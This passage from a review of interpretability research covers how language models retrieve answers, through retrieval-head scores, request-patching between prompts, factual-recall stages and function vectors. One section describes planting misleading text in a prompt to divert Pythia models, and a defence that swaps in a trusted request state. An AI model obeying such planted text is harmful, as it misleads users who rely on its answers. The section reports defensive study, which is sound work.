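The result could be circular, because the method picks heads that raise the answer's logit and removing them is bound to lower it. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle, and performance barely changed. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle, and removing such a head shouldn't hurt performance. Stronger evidence against circularity is that the damage is selective. With the top LOCOS heads ablated, the models could still name the country a city belongs to, answer questions about famous people and add two numbers, all with close to their usual accuracy. But accuracy on MuSiQue, where the model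 must combine facts from several paragraphs, fell from 0.55 to 0.08 in Qwen3-8B.

This ablation averages only the queries, so the ablated heads still write something but spread their attention roughly evenly over the text. The model lost the heads' ability to attend to a particular place. Their queries must therefore carry information the answer depends on, though the experiments don't identify where that information comes from.

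### Heads that read from the question

Both scores so far look at the moment when the model writes the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, look earlier, at the tokens of the question. For a question q and the set D of passages known to be relevant, their score is

QRscore(h) = (1 / |q|) · Σ_{t in q} Σ_{d in D} A_td

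This score is the attention a head sends from each question token to the relevant passages, averaged over those tokens. The experimenter needs to know which passages are relevant but not the answer, so the score can be computed on realistic tasks where nothing is copied word for word. The highest-scoring heads are called QRHeads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the top 32 of 1,024 heads by this score made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 by copy score did much less damage. Only eight heads were on both lists, because the scores measure different things. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because when the researchers found QRHeads from three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the top-64 lists shared at least 50 heads.

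QRHeads are also useful for search. Ranking past chat messages by the attention they received from 16 QRHeads found 85.6% of the relevant messages, compared with 81.5% for the same number of copy-scored heads, 73.2% for all heads and 59.8% for random heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what internal mechanism makes these heads effective.

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the QRHeads of Qwen3-8B lie in layers 17 to 20 of 36. Gema and colleagues' top ten LOCOS heads in the same model lie in layers 29 to 34. This order suggests that the middle-layer heads find the relevant passage and the later heads turn it into an answer, but the gap could also be partly an artefact. LOCOS counts only what a head adds directly to the output, and Gema and colleagues point out that this favours late layers, whose output has less processing ahead of it. They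 therefore checked against activation patching, which also captures indirect effects. The top ten patched heads were again mostly in late layers, but only two of them were also in the LOCOS top ten. The late concentration also doesn't appear in every model, since the top LOCOS heads in Gemma-3-12B range from the first layer to the last.

Ye and colleagues also found that a model can fail even when its retrieval heads rank the right text highly. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to follow a path from one point to another. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the correct connection still ranked in the top 5% by QRHead attention, but the absolute amount of attention on it fell sharply. When they used the QRHeads to choose tokens and then increased every head's attention to those tokens,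 performance on two harder long-text benchmarks rose by up to 25% in relative terms. This suggests that the QRHeads' rankings contained useful information that the model was not fully using.

### One question, three rankings

A head can score high on one measure and low on another, as this invented example shows. A long text contains the sentence "Mira keeps bees behind the chapel", the question is "Who makes honey?", and the model answers "Mira". Suppose three heads behave as follows.

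| Head | Attention from the question to the sentence | Top token when answering | Copy score for "Mira" | LOCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | "Mira" | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.10 | First token of the prompt | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.60 | First token of the prompt | 0 | 0.0 |

Head A puts half of its attention on "Mira", but its OV circuit would add only 0.2 to the name's logit at full attention, so it contributes 0.1. Head B puts 0.15 of its attention on "bees", and its OV circuit would add 12 at full attention, so it contributes 1.8. Subtracting 0.2 for the rest of the text, rescaled to the sentence's length, leaves 1.6. Head C links "honey" to the sentence about bees while the model reads the question, and does nothing when the model answers.

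Each score ranks a different head first. Removing the part of A's output that comes from the sentence would directly lower the answer's logit by 0.1, and removing the same part of B's output would directly lower it by 1.8. The effect of removing C depends on whether C's output reaches B's query and directs B's attention to "bees", which none of the scores measures. If it does, removing C could lower the logit by most of that 1.8. If B attends to "bees" without C's output, removing C might not lower the logit at all.

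Ablation can therefore show that a set of heads matters without showing that the score has found the right set, or the only one. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) masked 87 heads in OLMo-2-7B and reduced accuracy on a needle test from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads changed nothing. Bayram had selected the heads by how often their strongest attention fell on the needle. A stricter score based on copying produced a list that shared 47% of the two lists' combined members in OLMo and only 22% in a Qwen model.

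Retrieval heads cluster in certain layers, so a comparison that masks random heads from the whole model may show less damage simply because those heads are spread out. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, therefore draws the same number of random heads from each layer. A single random set can also mislead. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that masking 3 of 23 random sets in Llama-3.1-8B did at least as much harm as masking the 16 detected heads.

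### Do the same heads retrieve every token?

A score averaged over hundreds of tests gives one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead applied the copy test to each token separately. The needles were random strings of letters and digits, which the model could not have memorised. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads passed at an average token, and 238 passed at least once. The set also changed quickly. Of the heads that passed at either of two consecutive tokens, only 28% passed at both.

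They then had the model choose a token, identified the heads that were copying it, masked those heads and had it choose again. This lowered accuracy far more than masking an equal number of heads from the top of the fixed list, and accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 active heads were masked. Some heads on the fixed list started copying when the others were masked, but they did not make up for the loss.

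Part of that difference comes from how the experimenters chose the heads. They picked the active heads after seeing which token the model was about to produce, while a fixed list will always include some heads that are idle at the time. The experiment does show that averages hide which heads are active at a given moment, but it's weaker evidence that those heads have a special role.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger fixed pool, because the overlap between the active heads and the fixed list falls from 0.35 with the top 20 heads to 0.12 with the top 100. But they measure overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set. With 13 active heads, the overlap with a list of 100 cannot exceed about 0.13, even if every active head is on the list. The measured value, 0.1236, implies that on average more than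 12 of the 13 were on the list. For this model, the figures therefore support the opposite conclusion, that nearly all the copying at a typical step comes from a pool of about 100 heads, or a tenth of the total, with different members active at different times.

The model's final hidden state also predicts which heads will be active. Lin and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.966 for the current token and 0.915 for two tokens later, which they interpret as a sign of internal planning. The correlation for the current token is unsurprising, because the final state already contains what the heads wrote. For later tokens, it could arise simply because the state reflects how far the model has got through the string. Showing planning would require changing the state and seeing whether different heads became active.

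### Separating the request from the answer

The scores discussed so far are meant to find heads that attend to the answer or its surroundings. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, also looked for heads that process the request. They used AttnLRP, which starts from the answer's logit and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, over the activations that contributed to it. Each activation's share is called its relevance. Unlike LOCOS, AttnLRP accounts for indirect effects, so it can assign relevance to a head that affects the answer only through later heads.

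They first separated heads that use the prompt from heads that use the model's memory. In one example, a passage claims that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, and the question is what he has worked as. "Firefighter" can come only from the passage, while "boxer" comes from memory. For each head, they computed

D_h = (average relevance for the false answer, with the passage) − (average relevance for the true answer, without it)

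The 100 heads with the highest values are "in-context" heads and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric" heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 in-context heads hurt the model's answers from a passage about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by copy score.

Removing in-context heads also hurt answers when there was no passage, which would be surprising if they only retrieved words from a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question, so they added up the relevance of each head's attention separately for the question and for the answer's words in the passage. Heads with the most relevance on the question are task heads, and those with the most on the answer's words are retrieval heads. Relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance on the answer's words peaked later.

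Two interventions tested these labels. In the first, the researchers recorded the outputs of 40 task heads while the model read a question, such as one about a person's occupation. They added those outputs to a run on another person's biography, with no question in the prompt. Llama's response included the right detail about the new person 94.75% of the time, compared with 18% for random heads. In the second, they hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and forced 40 retrieval heads to attend to it. The model produced the title 93.45% of the time, compared with 15.94% for random heads.

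The first intervention is more direct evidence of how the two groups work together. The recorded outputs came from a prompt about another person, so they could not have contained the new person's occupation. Like a pointer, they specified what to retrieve, and something later in the network retrieved it. But Kahardipraja and colleagues did not check whether the inserted outputs changed where the retrieval heads attended, so it is unclear whether those heads retrieved the occupation. The second intervention cannot settle this, because the experimenters set the attention themselves.

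Task heads also appear to be specific to one kind of request. The heads found using questions did not work for translation, but a different set of 15 heads made the model translate without instructions. This fits the earlier finding in GPT-2 Medium that different heads direct largely the same mover heads on different tasks.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Retrieval heads can also indicate whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues measured how strongly each retrieval head's output at the last position favoured the token t that the model was about to produce. They then trained a linear classifier on these measurements to distinguish the two kinds of answer. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

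To find the place in the passage, they combined what each head writes with where it looks:

source = the position j that maximises Σ_h w_h · L_h(t) · A_j^h

Here w_h is the head's weight in the classifier, L_h(t) is how strongly the head writes the token t, and A_j^h is its attention to position j. The top-scoring position was correct 97% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 96% for a Mistral model and 84% for Gemma 2. Tracing relevance back to the input did better, at 96 to 99%, but it needs an extra backward pass. The classifier uses numbers that the model computes anyway. Someone could use either method to check whether a model's answer came from a supplied document.

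Neither method explains why the model chose that source. Suppose the text about Mira also mentions that Tomas keeps goats, and the question changes to "Who makes cheese?" Head B now attends to "goats" and writes "Tomas". Its LOCOS score could be the same as before, and source tracing would correctly point to the sentence about Tomas. Both methods measure the lookup only after the model has chosen between bees and goats. They would also give the same results whether the question had changed head B's query or earlier heads had marked the right sentence for head B to find. To tell these apart, researchers have to keep the text fixed, change only the request, and move activations between the two runs to see which ones carry the change.

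## Swapping layer states between prompts: from request to answer

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) ran the coarsest version of that experiment. They copied the entire residual stream at the final position of one prompt into the same layer and position of a second prompt, then let the rest of the model run. The activations at earlier positions still come from the second prompt, so the answer shows how much information the final position had gathered by that layer.

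Suppose the first prompt tells a story about Christopher, a veterinarian in Valencia, and asks for the city. The second tells a story about Michael, an architect in Cusco, and asks for the main character's name. If the model still answers "Michael" after a state from the first prompt is inserted into the second, the later layers got all the information required for the answer from the second prompt. If it answers "Valencia", the inserted state already held the first prompt's answer. "Cusco" is the most revealing result because it is the right answer to neither prompt. It appears if the inserted state carried the request for a city but no city yet, so that the later layers retrieved one from the second story, the only one available to them. Variengien and Winsor call this outcome request-patching.

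### From layer 13 to layer 27

Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 32 layers, produced all three outcomes, depending on which layer's state was swapped. The results are averages over 100 swaps, and the table shows the answers the example would give.

| Layer of the swap | Answer | What the inserted state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 13 | "Michael" (request 2, context 2) | Nothing that affected the answer |
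| 15 to 16 | "Cusco" (request 1, context 2) | The request |
| After 27 | "Valencia" (request 1, context 1) | The finished answer |

(The written definitions of the boundary layers swap the labels for the first and last rows, but the plotted results use this order.) Every prompt ended with "The answer is" followed by an opening quotation mark, so the last token itself gave no information about the question.

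When the states were swapped at layer 15 or 16, the model answered request 1 from context 2 as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Accuracy on this measure rose abruptly from chance to normal between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that a single layer works out the request. They suspect that earlier layers process the question at its own tokens and that attention then carries the result to the final position. Swapping states at the final position can show only when that result arrives. The answer forms later, somewhere between layers 16 and 27.

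The later layers can still attend to the second prompt's own question, but they evidently make little use of it once the final position holds a different request.

### Fifteen tasks and eighteen models

To find out how general this is, Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a collection of 15 retrieval tasks in six areas, including translation, factual recall and computer code. They describe each prompt as a context C, a small table of facts, and a request R, which picks out one entry. Within a task, every request has to make sense for every context, because otherwise "request 1 on context 2" would have no right answer.

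The experiments covered 18 models from four families, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. In 106 combinations of model and task, the model got more than 70% of ordinary prompts right. In 98 of these, a swap at the best layer gave the answer to request 1 on context 2 at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives to a correct answer. Choosing the best layer separately for each combination somewhat inflates this result. On the question-answering task, however, every model had a range of layers where the swap worked, somewhere between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

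The swap also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after. The middle-layer state therefore reflects what the question asks for, not just its wording or position.

The clearest exception was the induction task in large models. The prompt lists pairs of random strings, such as "etmNX:TzgIS", and then repeats the first half of one pair for the model to complete. The request here is the repeated string, and moving it to the final position and finding its partner can each be done in a single layer. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models, which have many heads per layer, repeat both steps in overlapping layers, so no layer separates the two. They did not test this. If they are right, the clean division depends partly on the request being hard enough to need several layers.

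Llama 2 70b is also unusual because the swap worked best between layers 39 and 43 for every task, including induction. In most other models, the best layer for induction came earlier than for the other tasks. Variengien and Winsor don't know whether the model's size or some detail of its design causes this.

### A head for Cusco

The division into stages looks much less clear at the level of single heads. For each prompt, Variengien and Winsor used path patching on Pythia-2.8b to list the heads and MLPs that contributed more than 3% of the total direct effect on the answer. Two prompts shared only 18% of these components on average. When they repeated the measurement on the same prompts with different comparison prompts, the lists overlapped by 83%, so measurement noise explains little of the variation.

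Which heads retrieve the answer depends partly on the question. But even among prompts that all ask for the city, the overlap in these heads was only 23%. One reason is that some heads retrieve only particular cities. Head 9 in layer 22 attends to the city and raises its logit when the city is "Cusco", but contributes little for other cities. Head 3 in layer 20 does the same for "Valencia".

The late stage is therefore a range of layers in which a different mixture of components retrieves the answer for each prompt. As with the copy scores in the previous section, averaging over many stories would hide the "Cusco" head, although that head matters a good deal for stories set in Cusco. A search limited to attention heads would miss the late MLPs, which made most of the largest direct contributions in this model.

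An artificial state might also push the late layers into behaviour they never show on real prompts. To check, Variengien and Winsor compared swapped runs with ordinary prompts that had the same context and request. They inserted the layer state from a prompt requesting the character's name into prompts that asked for the season. Heads that had been attending to the season mostly stopped, and others began attending to the name. The heads' attention to the name was about 7% weaker than on the ordinary prompts, and their direct effect was about 11% weaker, so the late layers were working roughly as usual.

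### Does the request steer the late heads?

The swapped answers alone do not show that the request directs attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request for a city adds 3 to the logit of every city name, and that the late layers add 3 to the logit of every important word in the story, whatever the question. After the swap, "Cusco" gains 6, while "Valencia", "Michael" and "architect" gain 3 each. The model answers "Cusco" with odds of about 20 to 1 over each of the others, although no late head has used the request. This mechanism would also produce the results in the table for swaps at early and late layers.

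The shift in attention rules out this extreme version for Pythia-2.8b, because the late heads did respond to the inserted request. But attention doesn't fully explain the result. Variengien and Winsor also left the final-position state unchanged and forced every head to attend to the story as it would for a question whose answer is the name. The name's average probability reached only 0.14, compared with 0.69 after the full swap. The heads contributed about as much as on ordinary prompts, but the MLPs contributed 26% less.

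In that test, the final position still held the request for a season. Variengien and Winsor speculate that the late MLPs detect the mismatch and suppress the name. A simpler possibility is that these MLPs normally raise the logits of words of the requested kind, but received a name instead of a season. Either way, the request seems to influence the answer both through which positions the heads attend to and through some route that bypasses their attention.

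### Overwriting a planted instruction

If the final position holds the request in a form that can be moved, a trusted request could overwrite a corrupted one. Variengien and Winsor tested this as a defense against prompt injection, which is text planted in a prompt to divert a model from its task. They asked Pythia-12b for the city where a story took place, but first inserted a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, saying that it took place in some other city. Accuracy fell to 15.5%. They then took the final-position state from one clean prompt that a person had checked and inserted it into each corrupted run, which raised accuracy to 97.5%. On stories without planted text, the swap lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

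The smaller Pythia-410m performed fairly well despite the Russian text but scored 0% with a planted English sentence about "the next story". The swap raised that score to 70.5%.

This works only if the person in charge already knows what the request should be, and the experiment used only one type of question. The late layers also still read the untrusted text, so the swap does not protect against text that corrupts the story. In the peer-reviewed version, Variengien and Winsor (2025) describe the supervision as partial for this reason and add that every request in ORION is for only one attribute.

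They also tried to use the swaps to detect when a model was answering the wrong question. If the model was already answering the right one, exchanging states with a trusted prompt should change nothing. For Pythia-12b, this test flagged 94% of the prompts with the Russian text. But it flagged only 36% of prompts where the planted city happened to be correct, compared with 21% of prompts where the planted text had no effect on the model's answers. The method is therefore poor at detecting when a model has given the right answer for the wrong reason.

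### When the answer is not in the prompt

Factual recall differs from the other tasks in ORION because the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so a model that completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" must get "Apple" from its weights. Request-patching still works if the relation ("is owned by") counts as the request and the subject ("Beats Music") as the context. Swapping states in the middle layers transfers the relation but leaves the subject unchanged.

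This agrees with an earlier result by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which blocked attention instead of swapping states. They used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They stopped the final position from attending to chosen words, over several layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% at earlier layers. This layer order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

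Geva and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. The researchers converted the state at the subject's last token into logits and took the top 50 words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the words were ones that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Switching off ten early MLPs in a row lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off the attention layers instead lowered it by less than 30%.
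2. The relation reaches the final position.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, the word that some attention layer's output favoured most was the model's eventual answer. The figure for MLPs was 31.3%.

Extraction does more than copy the attribute from the subject's position. At that position, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the vocabulary, but it ranked first in the attention layer's output. In 30.2% of these cases, the weights of a single head already linked the subject to the attribute. Such a head stores some of the knowledge in its weights, so its OV circuit does more than a name mover's.

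These figures come from reading intermediate states as if they were final ones, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is only approximate, especially in early layers. The first step may also depend on the model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Early MLPs mattered most at the subject's position in the GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence for this difference is somewhat mixed, because one of their three tests showed little effect from disrupting those attention layers. They attribute that result to the test failing to suppress attention properly.

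The third step is more contentious. Geva and colleagues describe the final position as querying the subject for the attribute that the relation specifies. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, traced each head's contribution back to the words it had read, again mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found that heads were much less selective than this description suggests. Some heads read the subject and raise the scores of the same attributes whatever the relation. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads read the relation and raise the scores of many countries at once, whoever the subject is. The correct answer scores highest because it is the one word that both groups raise.

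This is close to the invented example above, in which neither contribution needed the other. Steering is still possible, because the relation sometimes affects how strongly the subject heads attend, and another group of heads reads both the subject and the relation. But "relation first, subject later" describes only when information arrives, not whether the later step uses the earlier one.

### Which layers can copy a name

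Swapping a state shows when the answer has reached the final position, but not which layers could have fetched it unaided. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, tested this directly in the base version of Qwen3-8B. Their prompts state a name and ask for it back, for example "Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. To give the final position access to the name during one window of layers only, they ran the model three times:

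1. They ran the prompt up to the start of the window and saved the state at the name's position.
2. They ran a copy of the prompt with an unrelated stand-in for the name, inserted the saved state at the start of the window, and saved the state at the final position when the window ended.
3. They ran the stand-in prompt afresh, inserted that final-position state at the end of the window, and let the model finish.

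All the other words were blocked from attending to the name throughout.

With windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers, the model never produced the name when the window lay in the first half of its 36 layers. In the second half it often did, and the widest windows came close to full success. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while narrow windows around layer 24 mostly failed. The reverse experiment, which removed attention to the name in only one window, gave the same pattern, with failures most common in those two regions and rare around layer 24.

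The two groups of layers are close to the QRHeads (layers 17 to 20) and the top LOCOS heads (layers 29 to 34) of Qwen3-8B. He et al. studied layers rather than individual heads, so it is not known whether the same heads are responsible.

The early layers still help indirectly. Success generally rose when He and colleagues let the layers outside the window attend to the stand-in. These layers cannot have supplied the name, since the stand-in was unrelated to it, but they may have helped the later layers find the right position.

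Other words in the prompt matter too. He and colleagues stopped every position except the last from attending to the name, while the last position could still attend to it at every layer. Almost half the time, the model then named the right person in the wrong words, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". For two of the five prompt formats, it often gave the wrong answer, such as "Mouse" instead of "Nobel" when asked which item in a list was a person's name.

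In those two formats, the final position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. Restoring that attention by hand made the model answer with the right person again almost every time. The name's key cannot have changed, because later words don't affect it. So the drop must come from a different query at the final position, or from other words' keys drawing attention away.

When the final position could attend only to the surrounding words and not to the name, almost every answer was wrong, so those words do not simply hold a copy of the name. A fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", sometimes did hold enough information to recover it. But letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two layers restored much of the exact copying. Of the pairs of layers that He and colleagues tried, layers 5 and 6 worked best overall.

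Late retrieval therefore depends partly on computation that happens very early and away from the final position. Request-patching cannot detect this computation because the swap leaves those positions unchanged. All of these results come from one model and very short prompts, and He and colleagues excluded from the window experiment any prompts that already failed when the other words could not attend to the name.

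### Where the stages overlap

Other swaps support the general order. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer either from a passage or from memory. The choice between the two seems to be settled by about layer 16. The answer then forms mainly between layers 18 and 24 if it comes from memory, and between layers 24 and 28 if it comes from the passage.

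In other cases the two stages overlap. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines a model trained to output the number of the relevant document. The signal for the right document builds up from layer 11 to layer 20, but the first digit of its number already emerges between layers 18 and 19.

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same boundary with a narrower intervention. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent a country is in. They removed the part of the final-position state that distinguishes continents, then isolated a direction that distinguishes countries. This direction correctly identified the country at all 36 layers. Deleting or reversing it harmed the answer more than random changes did, but only from layer 28 onwards. By then the state already favoured the right continent on 96.9% of questions, up from 69.8% at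 layer 21. Wei and colleagues call this "an overlapping mechanism rather than a discrete pipeline". The pattern varied between models on a related task with two countries in the prompt. Gemma showed a partial overlap in its middle layers, while Llama had no sustained range of layers in which the request direction mattered.

Their "request" is the country, which Geva and colleagues would call the subject, so the two timelines are not directly comparable. The direction may also miss much of what the model uses. Reversing it at layer 32 changed the preferred answer on 15 of 96 questions, while replacing the whole state changed it on all 96. Swapping the whole state has large effects partly because it moves the request, any half-formed answer and everything else at that position.

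Removing a layer also damages everything that later layers build on its output, so removal tests can seem to contradict late retrieval. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes from such tests that shallow layers dominate retrieval. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, compare removing layers with swapping their outputs in one model, Qwen3.5-9B. In this hybrid model, most layers replace ordinary attention with linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size summary. The task was to look up a word in a list of eight pairs. Removing the first block of three linear-attention layers cut accuracy to 1%, but swapping that block's final-position output between prompts never changed which word the model looked up. The block keeps the words distinguishable, and a linear map could replace it with no loss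 of accuracy on this task.

The block in layers 16 to 18 behaved in the opposite way. Removing it left accuracy at 100%, because later layers made up for the loss. But when Zeng and colleagues swapped only its output at the final position, the model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. This swap is much narrower than request-patching, because it changes only what one block writes to the stream. It also gives clearer evidence that the block steers later attention, since the ordinary attention layer just above it shifted its attention to the other prompt's entry. When they recomputed that layer's queries without the block, the layer picked out the right entry only about half the time, whereas recomputing the keys without the block made almost no difference.

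No single block had this effect in the two largest models they studied, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Several blocks each direct their own later attention layers, and the researchers had to swap all of these blocks together to redirect the answer. This worked in 98% and 75% of cases, respectively. In models like these, some of the request is still arriving after the first lookup has begun.

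## Paired prompts that separate retrieval heads from upstream heads

Swapping a whole layer state moves the request along with everything else stored at that position. A finer method is to patch heads one at a time between two prompts that differ in only one property. Patching a head should shift the answer in a predictable direction if the head's output depends on that property, and change nothing otherwise.

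In the marble story, this means changing what Sally saw without changing where she looks. In one version, the marble moves from the basket to the box while Sally is away, and in the other it moves from the box to the basket while she watches. She looks in the basket both times. A head that writes "basket" has the same output in both versions, so patching it from the first into the second has no effect. Patching a head that signals that Sally missed the move should instead change the second answer to "box", where the marble started in that version.

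### One property at a time

Yang and colleagues built such pairs for a rule-learning task and tested them mainly on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a three-token pattern, either ABA or ABB, and a third example with its last token missing. The tokens are random, so the model cannot guess the answer from words that usually go together, but it got 95% of the prompts right. The table shows the design with ordinary words.

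| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cup tree cup; shoe rain shoe | fish lamp | fish |
| Source of the patch, abstract condition | tree cup cup; rain shoe shoe | lamp fish | fish |
| Source of the patch, token condition | cup tree cup; shoe rain shoe | lamp fish | lamp |

In the abstract condition, the source prompt follows the other rule but has the same answer as the original. A head that carries only "fish" therefore does not change the answer, while a head that carries the rule should make the model apply ABB to "fish lamp" and answer "lamp". In the token condition, the source prompt keeps the rule but swaps the last two words. A head that carries only the rule does not change the answer, while a head that carries the answer should change it to "lamp".

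Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each patch with a causal mediation score. Let y be the original answer, y* the answer that the patch should produce, f the logits before patching and f* the logits after it. Then

s = [f*(y*) − f*(y)] − [f(y*) − f(y)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "fish" has a logit of 14 and "lamp" a logit of 9 before the patch, and that they have 12.5 and 10.5 after it. The score is

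s = (10.5 − 12.5) − (9 − 14) = −2 + 5 = 3

The model still outputs "fish", but the odds in favour of "fish" have dropped from about 148:1 to about 7:1. A positive score means the patch shifted the model towards the predicted answer, whether or not its output changed.

With 5,120 heads, some will score high by chance. In the extended version of their paper, Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the patched and unpatched values 5,000 times. They kept only heads whose average score exceeded the highest score of any head in 95% of the shuffles.

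The scores depend only on what a head writes, so they can miss where the model selects the answer. Suppose a late head's QK circuit determined which word the rule calls for, and its OV circuit then wrote "fish". The head's output would be much the same in both prompts of the abstract condition, so it would count only as a retrieval head, even though it also selected the word.

### From the rule to the word

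The experiment picked out three groups of heads in Llama-3.1-70B:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, have an effect in the abstract condition at the last word of each complete example. They attend from that word to the earlier word that it repeats: the first word under ABA and the second under ABB.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, have an effect in the abstract condition at the final position. They attend from there to the last words of the complete examples.
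- Retrieval heads, in later layers, have an effect in the token condition at the final position. They attend to the word that the model is about to output.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sequence of three steps. The symbol abstraction heads label "cup" and "shoe" as A, their role in the pattern. The symbolic induction heads collect these labels and predict that another A comes next. The retrieval heads then look up which word is A in the unfinished pattern and output "fish". A head's score for one group was largely unrelated to its scores for the other two, which the researchers took to mean that the groups are separate.

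They also ablated the heads of each group in order of their scores. In all three cases, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer instead of each chosen head, and had to ablate almost every head in the model to get the same result. This control is lenient because the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to support the answer. But they later added a comparison with randomly chosen heads, and removing those was also far less harmful.

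The same three stages appeared in all the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested, but the evidence was weak in four GPT-2 models, which also did poorly on the task. The stages also appeared when the models completed letter strings and verbal analogies. But on the verbal analogies, the heads' scores for synonyms and antonyms had low or negative correlations. The order of the stages therefore seems more general than the particular heads that carry them out.

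Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, repeated the ABA and ABB experiment on three smaller models. In Gemma 2-2B, which has 26 layers, the leading heads of the three groups were in layers 3 to 12, 12 to 17 and 17 to 25, counting from zero. Mostly the same heads led each group whether the prompt contained one example or ten. As examples were added, these heads' scores grew up to eightfold and accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% to 99%.

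### Function vectors

The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. It is a sum of head outputs, averaged over many prompts whose examples show the task. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. To find the heads involved, researchers scramble the answers in the examples, patch in one head's average output from intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

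Yang and colleagues first reported that, across all the heads in Llama-3.1-70B, this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the score for symbolic induction but only 0.13 with a standard measure of ordinary induction heads. The standard measure is how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In the extended version of the paper, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.11.

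Symbolic induction heads are therefore mostly not ordinary induction heads, though they do something similar. They attend to an earlier instance of a role rather than an earlier copy of a token. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related case in which models learn to sort words into two classes, and characterises the heads that read the labels as induction heads that match on a class.

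Wessel tested the connection with function vectors more directly. In Gemma 2-2B, she computed one vector for each rule from prompts with ten examples, then added each vector at the final position of prompts with no examples. These prompts, such as "fish ^ lamp ^", give no reason by themselves to prefer either word.

| Condition | Answers that follow ABA | Answers that follow ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
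| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector is an average over prompts with different words, so it cannot contain "fish" or "lamp". It specifies which word to fetch, like a pointer, and the retrieval heads have to supply the word. Ablating nine retrieval heads removed most of the effect, while ablating seven symbolic induction heads reduced it much less, as one would expect if the vector replaces their output.

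But Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. At its natural strength, the vector raised accuracy on ABA only from 1% to 2%. At ten times that strength, it raised accuracy to 55%. The experiment shows that the later heads can act on such a signal, but it is weaker evidence about how much the model ordinarily depends on this one vector.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

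Sahin and colleagues applied the same design to false beliefs. In one version of a story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the other version, she watches the truck move. The model has to predict where Alice would look for it. Two other stories are about a friend's hair colour and a library book.

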